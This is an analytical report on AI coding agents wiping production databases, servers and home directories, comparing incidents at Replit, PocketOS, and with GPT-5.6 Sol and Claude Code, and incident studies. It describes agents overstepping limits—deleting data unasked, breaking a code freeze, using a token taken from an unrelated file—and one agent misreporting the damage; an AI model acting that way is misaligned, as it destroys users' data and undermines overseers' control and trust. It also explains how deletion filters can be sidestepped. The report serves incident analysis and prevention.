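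Planning mode addressed only part of Lemkin's complaint. He could now talk to the agent during a freeze without letting it edit anything, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. The best argument for the change is that it moves part of the freeze from the prompt into the harness.

None of the announced measures changes the model's tendency to attempt such a command. Replit's choice of remedy is weak evidence of what it thought the cause was, because a company that builds on other firms' models can change its databases in a weekend but has little say over how those models are trained.

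### How the explanations fare

The best-supported explanation for the deletion is that the agent had excessive permissions. Replit acknowledged that development and production shared a database. With separate databases, the same command would have damaged only a test copy. But the permissions don't explain why the agent ran the command.

Unclear instructions are the weakest explanation, though the case does not quite rule them out. A ban on all changes without permission leaves almost no room to read rebuilding the tables as part of the job. If vagueness had been the problem, restating the freeze after the deletion should have helped, but the agent broke it again two days later. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one episode and the prompts are unpublished. The instruction may also have been missing from the model's context when it deleted the database. The project had taken more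 than 100 hours, long enough for a harness to have shortened the conversation several times. The agent quoted `replit.md` after the deletion, but that shows only that it could read the file by then.

A capability error fits well if the agent's own account is roughly right. The agent would have misread an empty result as a broken database and used a standard command to repair it. It may also have assumed that a database reached from a development workspace was a development database, which would have been a sensible guess on most platforms. But a capability error does not explain why the agent didn't ask first, as instructed.

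Learned carelessness would explain that, and the repeated violations look more like a stable tendency than a single slip. But Lemkin was using the same product with the same missing controls each time, which could also explain the repetition. The case also does not cleanly match the refined version of the hypothesis, which predicts neglect of data outside the task, because the app existed to display the contacts. It may be that databases in training environments usually hold sample records that a script can recreate, and that a model therefore learns to treat rebuilding the tables as a harmless repair even when the database is central to the task. Nothing published about this case tests that guess. The most useful evidence would be the model's reasoning just before the command, which nobody has released.

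It isn't certain which model issued the command. The Stack reports that Lemkin's agent used a combination of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. heise online says that he had apparently switched from Opus to Sonnet by then because of cost and performance. Neither Replit nor Lemkin has published a log identifying the model, and none of the accounts contains information about how either model was trained.

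Gil reports that Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Replit later described its new features and the design of its separate databases, but it does not appear to have published a reconstruction of the agent's commands. Lemkin kept using the product, and in 2026 Masad appeared on stage at SaaStr's conference to react to the agents SaaStr now runs.

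## Other production databases and servers destroyed by agents

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is better documented than Replit's, because PocketOS and its hosting company have both published the destructive command.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane describes how an agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent ran in Cursor's code editor on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on the servers of PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

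Deleting the volume required a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains for the company's services, and he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and the backups he could see disappeared with it.

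Crane doesn't explain why deleting a disk would fix a credential mismatch. The standard container version of Postgres, a widely used database, sets its password only when it starts with an empty disk, so developers who hit a password mismatch on a test copy often wipe the disk and start again. If PocketOS's database worked this way, which is a guess, the agent applied a common fix for a throwaway database to a live one.

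When Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It added, "I violated every principle I was given". Like the Replit agent's messages, this reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, though Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* remarks that it reads like a confession.

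The agent also quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Crane writes that the rules it cited are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with his own project's rules. The purpose of the git rule obviously extends to deleting a disk, but its wording covers only git commands, and the agent hadn't run one. The case is therefore weaker evidence of an agent breaking an explicit rule than the apology suggests. It is still good evidence of an agent doing something destructive that nobody requested, because Railway confirms that part.

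### When it happened and what came back

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane, writing on a Saturday, said it happened "yesterday afternoon" and placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, gives the same date. ABC's report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), implies Saturday by calling Sunday the day after the incident, but Leib seems to have mistakenly used the date of Crane's post.

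When Crane wrote that post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. He had restored a three-month-old backup. Rental staff were meeting customers that morning without records of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data that Sunday, and Crane publicly confirmed the recovery. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is back up "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says, slightly more cautiously, "apparently in full". The claim that nothing was missing depends on Railway's own account, but Crane had been very critical of the company and would have had good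 reason to object if it were false.

Reports of the recovery time differ mainly because they count from different moments. Leib gives 30 minutes, counted from when Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane, and TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* gives an hour. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives two days, which is roughly the time since the deletion and the figure that mattered to the rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, reports "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery.

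### Who blames whom

Crane and Railway agree about the command but disagree about the token permissions that allowed it. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning its holder can do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers narrower tokens, including ones for a single project or environment, and that this token had access to the whole account. He conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

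Railway's reply answers only part of the complaint. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists are mostly restricted in where they work. Crane also wanted to restrict what a token can do, so that one for managing domains could never delete a volume. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, but Crane needed to manage the domains of a live service. A token limited to production could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

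Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane pointed to a line in Railway's documentation warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and argued that a copy kept in the same place as the original is not a backup. Abdelwahab said that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company also keeps separate copies at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Railway took about two days to confirm that those copies would help, so customers evidently couldn't count on them.

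Both sides agree that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while the same request through the API took effect immediately. Cooper told ABC that the agent had called an old API endpoint that lacked this delay. Railway has since added the delay to that endpoint, so the customer would now have 48 hours to undo an identical request.

Cursor does not appear to have given its own account of the incident. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising "Destructive Guardrails" that can block commands dangerous to production. Nobody has explained why the guardrails didn't block this command. A check that looks for dangerous programs could easily miss it, because `curl` is usually harmless and the danger was in the text of the request.

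Each of these parties has an interest in how the incident is described. Crane faced angry customers and had contacted lawyers, while Cooper described the event as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. According to Computing, some users on X put much of the blame on Crane for trusting an agent with critical work. Still, the most important facts here come from two parties who had reasons to contradict each other but did not: the agent deleted a production volume without being asked, using a token from an unrelated file.

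### A comparison that erased the database

In a case from July 2026, an agent destroyed a live database with a command whose name suggests it only compares things. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells the developer's Reddit post in Russian. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website with Claude Opus 5, and had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's layout and content.

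The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's layout matched to a description in the code. Prisma saves each layout change as a migration, a step it can replay. The command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of a layout, and sometimes needs a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties before replaying the migrations. The agent gave the command the live database's address as the shadow database.

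Prisma emptied the live database, as it does with any shadow database, and started rebuilding it from a folder of outdated migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held almost 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and ratings. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old migrations had never included them. Backups and other copies restored much of the content, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site.

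Antipov's headline attributes this to the model confusing production with a test environment. The command is also consistent with the agent knowing the database was live but not knowing that this option would erase it. Checking which database it was connected to would have caught the first mistake, but catching the second would have required reading Prisma's documentation.

Madden (2026), who works at Prisma, blames the tools, writing in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such incidents in general "aren't really agent failures". Madden was promoting Prisma 8, which removes both the shadow database and the reset command, so the argument is also a sales pitch. It is still persuasive for this case, since a comparison that can wipe one of its inputs would catch people out too.

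Opus 5 behaved better afterwards than the Replit agent, which first reported an empty database as though it had merely found it that way. Within minutes, Opus 5 wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. It did stop, whereas Abdelwahab claims that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse.

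### Reports with thinner evidence

Claude Code deleted the production setup of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, in a case reported in March 2026. NewMaxx (2026), in *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots*, relays the headline, which puts the loss at 2.5 years of records. *Claude Code Nuked a Developer's Production Database and 2.5 Years of Records*, a second-hand account, adds that the agent had enough access to destroy the snapshots as well as the database. It also claims that the agent can't tell a test environment from production and has no instinct to double-check. It cites no command, message or log to support this claim, which is therefore an opinion about agents in general, so the case is useful here mainly as a second example of an agent being able to delete snapshots along with the original.

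In November 2026 a Codex user, lasertiger, reported that an agent had wrecked a server after being told to reboot it. The user filed the report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, on Codex's public issue tracker and gave the model as GPT-6 Sol, running on a Linux machine in Amazon's cloud. Systemd starts and supervises the other services on most Linux systems, so a server without it may not start at all. The user puts the cost at more than $10,000, but that figure and the description of the damage come only from the user's report.

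A reboot normally takes one command, so damaging systemd and the containers went far beyond the request. The agent may have tried to fix whatever caused a reboot to fail, but this is conjecture. Damaging systemd normally requires administrator rights and changes to files outside the project directory. Under Codex's usual default, a person would have had to approve such changes, so the user had probably either loosened the settings or approved a command without realizing what it would do.

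A Swedish case from October 2026 probably didn't involve an agent. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* added that the agent had access to the production server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the claim as disputed on 14 October, the day Landymore's article appeared.

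The broadcaster, TV4, then denied that AI had deleted the season. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reports that TV4 blames human error and a failed backup for the loss, which forced a full re-edit of *The Challenge Sverige* and delayed its premiere until 2027. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, also reports the denial. TV4 isn't a neutral witness, but its explanation reflects badly on its own staff and backups. The season's edit does seem to have been lost, but there is no good reason to count it among deletions by agents.

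### Recurring patterns

That leaves four cases to compare, two of them with large gaps.

| | PocketOS | Opus 5 | DataTalks.Club | Codex server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine work in staging | Rework a website's comparison pages | Unclear | Reboot a server |
| Command | `volumeDelete`, sent to Railway | `prisma migrate diff`, with the live database as the shadow | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apparent belief | The deletion would affect only staging | The database was a test copy, or the command wouldn't erase it | Unclear | Unclear |
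| Permissions | An account-wide token from an unrelated file | A direct connection to the live database | Enough to delete the database and its snapshots | Probably administrator rights |
| Recovery | Complete, according to Railway, after about two days | Partial, from backups and other copies | Unclear | Unclear, with a claimed cost above $10,000 |
| Who reports it | Crane and Railway | The developer, through Antipov | Second-hand accounts | lasertiger |

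Mistaking the environment is the most common pattern. The PocketOS agent took a production volume for a staging one, the Opus 5 agent may have made a similar mistake, and Replit's agent worked in a development workspace that was connected to live data. In itself this is a capability error, and it is easy to make because a volume's identifier is a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether a business depends on the disk. Abdelwahab says a person can tell staging from production even when the programming interface doesn't distinguish between them, but people sometimes confuse the two as well.

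Only at PocketOS did the agent clearly use a credential it found along the way, and this doesn't look like a capability error. The agent needed a token, searched for one, recognised it and built a valid request with it, all of which took skill. Coding agents read passwords from project files as part of normal work, so using a stored credential is not suspicious by itself, but this one came from an unrelated file and the agent used it for an action outside the task. The case also complicates the idea of excessive permissions, because Crane never meant to give the agent access to Railway's deletion commands. The agent gained that access by persisting until it found a token he had left within its reach.

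An agent that deletes something to get past an obstacle also seems willing to proceed without asking. The PocketOS agent deleted data for this reason, and so did Replit's agent if it really rebuilt the tables because the database looked empty. As far as anyone can tell, the Opus 5 agent erased the data as a side effect of making a comparison, not to get past an obstacle.

This pattern fits learned carelessness best because, as suggested for Replit, a database in a disposable training environment is probably easy to recreate. Any token found there probably belongs to the task, too. But programmers also recommend wiping and recreating test databases in many forum answers and manuals, which a model is trained on before reinforcement learning begins. It could have learned to do this from them without learning when it is safe.

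One way to separate error from willingness is to ask whether the action would have been acceptable if the agent's belief had been true. If `prisma migrate diff` had only compared two layouts, the Opus 5 agent would have stayed within its job, so that case is close to a pure capability error. If the PocketOS volume had held only staging data, the agent would still have deleted a disk that nobody asked it to touch, using a token meant for something else. Its error explains the size of the loss, but it attempted the deletion because it was willing to proceed. Replit's agent would also have broken the freeze even if it had been working on a test copy.

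The test is only as reliable as the evidence of what the agent believed, which at PocketOS is an answer the agent gave after the deletion. If the agent had formed no view about the environment before sending the request, its error was closer to carelessness than to a mistaken belief.

The number of public cases in which an agent mistook production for a test environment is also misleading. An agent that wipes a real staging volume without asking does little harm, and its user is unlikely to write a widely read post about it. Cases become public when the data turns out to be live, so many of them will involve a mix-up between test and production, whatever made the agent willing to delete.

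## Files and home directories wiped on users' machines

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and within a week three developers reported on X that it had destroyed their data. OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports and said the usual cause was a specific command-line mistake. After the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, the company that trained the model never gave an explanation.

### Three reports about GPT-5.6 Sol

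Matt Shumer, an investor in AI companies, lost most of the files in his home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, projects and settings. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) gives the date as 10 July. Shumer was running a cleanup task in Codex's highly autonomous Ultra mode, in which the main agent can hand work to subagents. A subagent reviewing the work ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, which would have deleted the whole home directory if Shumer had not stopped it partway. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that he acknowledged using full-access mode.

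Joey Kudish said that Sol completed his task correctly and then started a cleanup he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which began deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered from backups and said that Sol needed to be "toned down".

Bruno Lemos lost a production database. In a screenshot that Ticong describes, Sol wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together. They often use a real database and empty its tables first so that every run starts from the same state. This is safe on a test copy. The AI Incident Database lists the loss as happening during local testing, so the project on Lemos's machine probably held the address of the live database. The screenshot doesn't show whether Sol had identified the tests as destructive before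 running them, or which database it expected them to use.

### How a cleanup can delete the real home directory

The mistake OpenAI identified involves HOME, an environment variable. Environment variables are named pieces of text that a program receives when it starts. HOME normally holds the path of the user's home directory, such as `/home/ana`, and many programs read their settings from that directory. Developers sometimes point HOME at an empty temporary folder before they run tests, so that the tests can't read or change the user's real settings. They delete the folder afterwards.

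This invented script tries to do that and deletes Ana's home directory instead:

```
(
  export HOME="$(mktemp -d)"
  ./run-tests.sh
)
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

1. When the script starts, HOME is `/home/ana`.
2. The opening parenthesis starts a second shell, which gets its own copy of every variable.
3. In the second shell, `mktemp -d` creates an empty folder, say `/tmp/tmp.x7Qd`, and `export` points HOME at it.
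4. The tests run and leave their files in the temporary folder, as intended.
5. The closing parenthesis ends the second shell, and its copy of HOME goes with it.
6. The last line runs in the first shell, where HOME has been `/home/ana` all along.

Moving the last line above the closing parenthesis would make the script safe. An agent can make the same mistake without any parentheses, because many harnesses start a new shell for each command. If the agent redefines HOME in one command and cleans up in the next, the cleanup runs with the original value.

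Running `echo "$HOME"` in the shell that is about to do the deleting would print `/home/ana` and expose the problem. A script that runs without pausing needs a check that can stop the deletion by itself. This line could replace the last one:

```
case "$HOME" in /tmp/*) rm -rf "$HOME" ;; esac
```

It deletes the folder only if the path begins with `/tmp/`.

Giving the temporary folder its own variable, such as SCRATCH, would also help. If the value of SCRATCH got lost between two commands, the variable would be empty and `rm -rf "$SCRATCH"` would delete nothing. HOME is a bad choice because, when its new value gets lost, it still has its old one, which points to the directory that holds nearly all the user's files.

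The agent wrote the script in the false belief that HOME still pointed to the temporary folder, which is a capability error. The script also deletes the path without checking it first, the kind of omission that learned carelessness predicts. But an agent that is certain of the value may see no reason to check, so one unchecked deletion doesn't establish a habit.

The AI Incident Database reports that Shumer's subagent "misexpanded" HOME, meaning that it put the wrong value in place of the variable's name. The database quotes the command with the path written out, but it isn't clear whether the subagent or the shell filled in the path. Normally the shell does this after the harness has passed on the command, so the model never sees the result. In that case, the agent probably didn't know what it was deleting. If the subagent wrote `/Users/mattsdevbox` itself, it could have seen the danger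 without looking anything up, because a folder directly under `/Users` on a Mac is normally somebody's home directory. That would be a worse failure than not printing a variable.

### What OpenAI found

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, reported on 16 July that the deletions most commonly happened when the model tried to redefine HOME in full-access mode, with neither the sandbox nor auto-review running (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). He didn't explain why the redefinition went wrong. One ordinary cause is a lost value, as in the script above.

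Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* misreports Sottiaux's explanation. It says the model accidentally cleared the HOME variable, which by itself would delete no files, and it changes "most commonly" to "almost always". The change in wording matters because Sottiaux's explanation doesn't cover all three public cases. It matches Shumer's and may match Kudish's, where a bad path also led to the home directory. It doesn't match Lemos's, where the agent emptied database tables by running tests. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that Lemos, like Shumer, was using full-access mode.

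The link with full access is strong evidence that this setting let the damage happen. Codex's default sandbox would have blocked the deletion of a home directory, as Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Agentic Blast Radius*. The link is a poor guide to how often Sol attempts such deletions, because a user whose sandbox blocked one lost nothing and had little reason to post about it. Sottiaux called the incidents extremely rare but gave no count. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card also describes absolute rates as low, though it reports that the model exceeded the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did.

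Sottiaux did not blame users alone. In a longer quotation in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), he writes that the accidental deletions are "not how we want the system to behave", even in full-access mode. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, for an earlier model, had already warned that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous operation such as `rm -rf`.

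"Honest mistake" is a fair description of the slip if the model believed that HOME was temporary, but it doesn't explain why Sol skipped the check or started a cleanup that Kudish hadn't asked for. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that, according to OpenAI, the model can carry out a destructive alternative instead of asking the user, and that system prompts urging it to be persistent make this worse. Pressure to keep going may therefore have contributed to some of the deletions, although none of the three users is known to have given such a prompt.

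Kudish's case is hard to explain by learned carelessness alone. If reward depends only on the tests, cleaning up a disposable container uses tokens and earns no reward, so such training should make unrequested cleanups rarer. The tendency to clean up probably comes from something else, perhaps text written by considerate engineers or a reward for leaving no clutter in the code. Learned carelessness could still explain why Sol cleaned up without checking the path.

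The training explanation fits Lemos's case better. Training on coding tasks directly encourages running tests, and an agent used to disposable databases might well stop checking which database a test will empty. But a junior engineer who has only worked with a proper test copy might also stop checking.

### What OpenAI changed

Sottiaux promised a detailed post-mortem "in the coming days", a revised developer message (the standing instructions that Codex sends to the model), more encouragement to use safer permission modes, and extra safeguards in the harness. According to Vaughan, a Codex release on the day of Sottiaux's post already recognised more ways of writing a forced `rm` and gave clearer reasons for rejecting one.

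A filter of this kind compares the text of a command with a list of known patterns, so it is unreliable against the HOME error. It may recognise `rm -rf $HOME`, but an agent could copy the value into another variable first, or delete the folder from inside a Python script. Vaughan says more generally that the detector can't anticipate every destructive command and needs the sandbox as a backup.

The press reported OpenAI's fuller follow-up in August, about a month after Sottiaux's post. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* attributes the deletions to the reuse of system variables such as HOME in temporary cleanup commands. OpenAI now instructs Codex not to reuse these variables. It also strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions and added reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behaviour.

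Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder, adds that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. The harness now performs the check that the model missed, so the safeguard should work even when the model fails to check the target, if the harness recognises the command as a deletion.

According to the same summary, OpenAI removed a way to activate full-access mode unintentionally. Some users may therefore have been running without a sandbox unknowingly, which weakens the common complaint that anyone who lost files was to blame. Shumer, however, knew which mode he was using.

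Auto-review would probably have caught a command to delete a home directory, but it can fail when the danger depends on the state of the project. Vaughan describes an April 2026 case in which an agent rewriting a program from Python to Go treated the rewrite as complete enough and deleted the user's entire project as cleanup. The reviewing agent approved the deletion. (Vaughan names Sol as the model, but OpenAI didn't release Sol until July.) The coding agent deleted the files it meant to delete, but they were still needed, so printing the path would not have helped. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have had to work out whether the new program could replace the old one.

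### Earlier slips with paths

Agents were deleting the wrong folders well before GPT-5.6. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* and Willison (2025) each describe a home directory that Claude Code deleted in late 2025. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI-generated script wipes developer's hard drive* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* identifies the model as GPT-5.3 Codex. A similar accident happened in late 2025 with Google's Antigravity, a code editor built around agents, when a user asked it to clear a project's cache.

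| Agent | Intended target | The slip | What it hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2025 | A stray folder literally named `~` | The agent left `~` unquoted, and the shell reads a bare `~` as the home directory | The home directory |
| Claude Code, December 2025 | Three project folders | The command ended with an extra `~/` | The three folders and the home directory |
| Antigravity, late 2025 | A project's cache | The path pointed to the top of the drive | The D: drive |
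| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | Python's cache folders | Badly escaped quotation marks shortened the path to a single backslash | The F: drive |

Nothing indicates that any of these agents meant to delete a home directory or a whole drive, but some of the mistakes were easier to see than others. In the December case, the command was only six words long, so rereading it would have been enough to catch the extra `~/`. In the November case, the agent wrote the folder's real name but overlooked how the shell would interpret it.

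The February mistake was much harder to spot, and even a careful reader of the script could easily have missed it. The agent's PowerShell script called an older Windows command program that treats backslashes and quotation marks differently, so the path became a lone backslash only when the text passed from one program to the other. Windows reads a lone backslash as the top of the current drive, and the script had turned off the confirmation prompt. Printing the path from the second program before deleting anything would have revealed the backslash.

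Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the command line, destroyed files in July 2025 without issuing a delete command. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out on Windows, asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. By his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command renames the file to the folder's name, so each file the agent moved replaced the one before it.

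The Gemini agent almost certainly didn't know it was destroying anything, because moving a file is normally harmless. It lost track of the state of the file system, and a single directory listing after creating the folder would have corrected the mistake. Training should encourage this sort of check, because it also helps the agent finish the task. The case looks much more like a capability error than carelessness about bystander data.

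Docker also describes a case in which the user had limited what the agent could delete. In early 2026, the investor Nick Davidov let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, organise his wife's desktop, and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has an interest in alarming stories. The agent may have deleted the folder by accident while trying to delete something else, or it may have disregarded the limit because it judged the folder to be clutter.

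### A deletion safeguard tested on real files

In August 2026 a Claude session deleted about 700 GB from developer Sebastien Guillemot's home directory while testing a tool meant to make deletion safer. Guillemot explains in *Bad news* (2026) that agents kept filling his disk with files in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary data. He asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a mechanism to give each agent its own disposable part of `/tmp`.

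According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Fable suggested detecting which agents were still running so that the tool wouldn't delete files in use, but Guillemot found the resulting code too complicated. Fable then started a new copy of itself to look for faults in the work. Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and automatically switched the model to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which ran the test that deleted the home directory. The lost files included a week of Guillemot's work.

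The two accounts differ on whether the agent targeted the home directory deliberately. Guillemot wrote that Claude tested the sandbox by running `rm -rf` on his home directory and that the sandbox didn't work. In that version, the agent chose the target and relied on an untested safeguard to protect it. Tom's Hardware attributed the deletion in its headline to a "variable collision", which usually means that two parts of a program use the same name for different things and one overwrites the other's value. That would be a mistake much like the HOME error. Both accounts could be true if the test used the home directory as a path that the safeguard was supposed to block, and the collision disabled the block.

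If Guillemot's account is accurate, this case looks more like a habit learned on disposable machines than any of the Sol reports do. In a training container, testing a deletion guard on the real home directory does no lasting harm if the guard fails. On a person's computer, the obvious precaution is to test the guard on a dummy folder of worthless files. The agent was also checking that its safeguard worked, which complicates any explanation based on a reluctance to check. It apparently didn't consider what would happen if the safeguard failed.

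Tom's Hardware suggests that switching models may have contributed. Opus 4.8 took over a half-finished test of another model's script and may have misunderstood how the parts fitted together. Nobody has shown that Fable would have run the test more safely.

### Losses without a known command

Other reports describe large losses but omit the command, which makes it hard to tell the slip from the missing check. In March 2026, users of the Codex app for Windows began reporting such losses on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. One user had told Codex, running GPT-5.4, to delete the unnecessary files in a project folder, and it deleted about 700 GB of files across the C: drive. He partly blamed himself for giving it full access.

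He noticed only when "permission denied" errors appeared for files in AppData, a folder where Windows programs keep their settings. The errors clearly showed that the deletion had spread outside the project. The agent may not have received them in time, because a harness often returns a command's output only after the command finishes or times out. If the agent did receive them while it was issuing more deletions, it had good reason to stop.

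A second post in the thread describes a loss on 7 March that is harder to explain as an overbroad cleanup. The user was working normally in full-access mode and hadn't asked for any deletion. The project suddenly appeared empty, and files were also missing from the desktop and several other project folders. Without the command, we can't tell whether the agent was cleaning up after itself, as Sol did for Kudish, or trying to do something else.

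In September 2026 a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post, but TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports the figures. That is about 468 files per second, far too fast for a model to have considered the files one by one. The agent almost certainly ran a script or a few sweeping commands, and a single wrong path could have caused the whole deletion, so the number of files doesn't show how many bad decisions the agent made.

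A later post in the Codex thread describes a loss that the agent may not have caused. On 22 September 2026, the day a Mac user first used the Codex app, everything in their Documents folder disappeared except the folder that the app creates there. The user had asked the agent to fill in a spreadsheet and had kept approvals on, and the sandbox limited the agent to the Codex folder. The session log contains no command to delete or move the Documents folder, and the only deletion it records is of a temporary file inside the project. The Trash also changed that afternoon, but `rm` deletes files without moving them to the Trash. The app itself or a file-syncing service could have removed the files, and the log contains no evidence that the model did.

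## Collections of incidents and what they count

Several research teams have collected hundreds of reports like these and sorted them by damage and cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, whose staging file system was mentioned earlier, has the most detailed collection of reports on damaged files.

### The file-system study

The researchers gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues, which users file to report problems with software. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61. The team excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The methods section gives no search terms or sampling rule, so it isn't clear how many similar reports the team missed.

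The researchers read 100 reports by hand to define labels for the damage and its causes. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 describe exploits (demonstrated attacks), and 83 describe weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated effect).

The damage figures cover all 207 incidents and exploits, so they mix accidents with attacks. Writes made up 44%, deletions 39% and leaks of secrets such as passwords 17%. If those shares apply to all 207 reports, about 81 involved a deletion. Anywhere from none to 49 of those could be exploits, so deletions make up between 20% and 51% of the confirmed incidents. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because the exploits on the paper's list often leak credentials. Many of the writes were also destructive. For example,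 agents replaced source files with placeholder text or cut them to zero bytes.

In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on to system files, secrets or the user's other files. A sandbox that confines an agent's writes to the project would prevent some of that harm, but none of the harm in the other 58% of reports.

### How the study codes causes

The researchers looked for causes in all 290 reports and often found more than one. They judged that the harness played a role in 218 reports, the model in 168 and the user in 105. The harness probably comes first partly because the counts include the 83 weaknesses. The reports include a complaint that Claude Code kept asking for approval after the user had allowed all edits, and a request for clearer warning labels. Nobody lost a file in these cases, so the figures don't show that harnesses cause more losses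 than models do.

The table matches the labels that bear most on deletion with the explanations they could support. The matching is not the researchers' own.

| Label in the study | Reports | Explanations it could support |
|---|---|---|
| The model pursued the wrong goal | 76 | Unclear instructions or capability error |
| The model went beyond the task | 50 | Unclear instructions or learned carelessness |
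| The model used a tool incorrectly | 27 | Capability error |
| The model ignored an instruction | 38 | Learned carelessness, among others |
| The instruction had dropped out of the prompt | 28 | None of the four, since the harness lost the instruction |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 | Excessive permissions |

The study's list of causes includes neither training nor failing to check. An agent that deletes the wrong folder gets a label for the wrong action, whether it never looked or looked and misread what it saw. Unclear requests have no label either, because the labels for the user's role cover only approvals. One report describes an agent that repeatedly took ambiguous feedback as an instruction to delete, and the study's categories provide no way to attribute part of that to the wording. The counts therefore leave out two of the four explanations.

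In 28 of the 56 reports of an agent not following an instruction, the instruction was no longer in the prompt. This makes it more plausible that the freeze instruction was also missing from the Replit agent's prompt. However, GitHub issues usually don't show what the model's prompt contained, so this label often depends on the user's guess.

### Larger collections from GitHub and X

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, started with 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these down to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. The reviewers rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical in severity. Data loss occurred in 170 of the 547. The other failures include one in which Claude Code set up an oversized cloud database, which the developer discovered six months later from a $2,400 bill.

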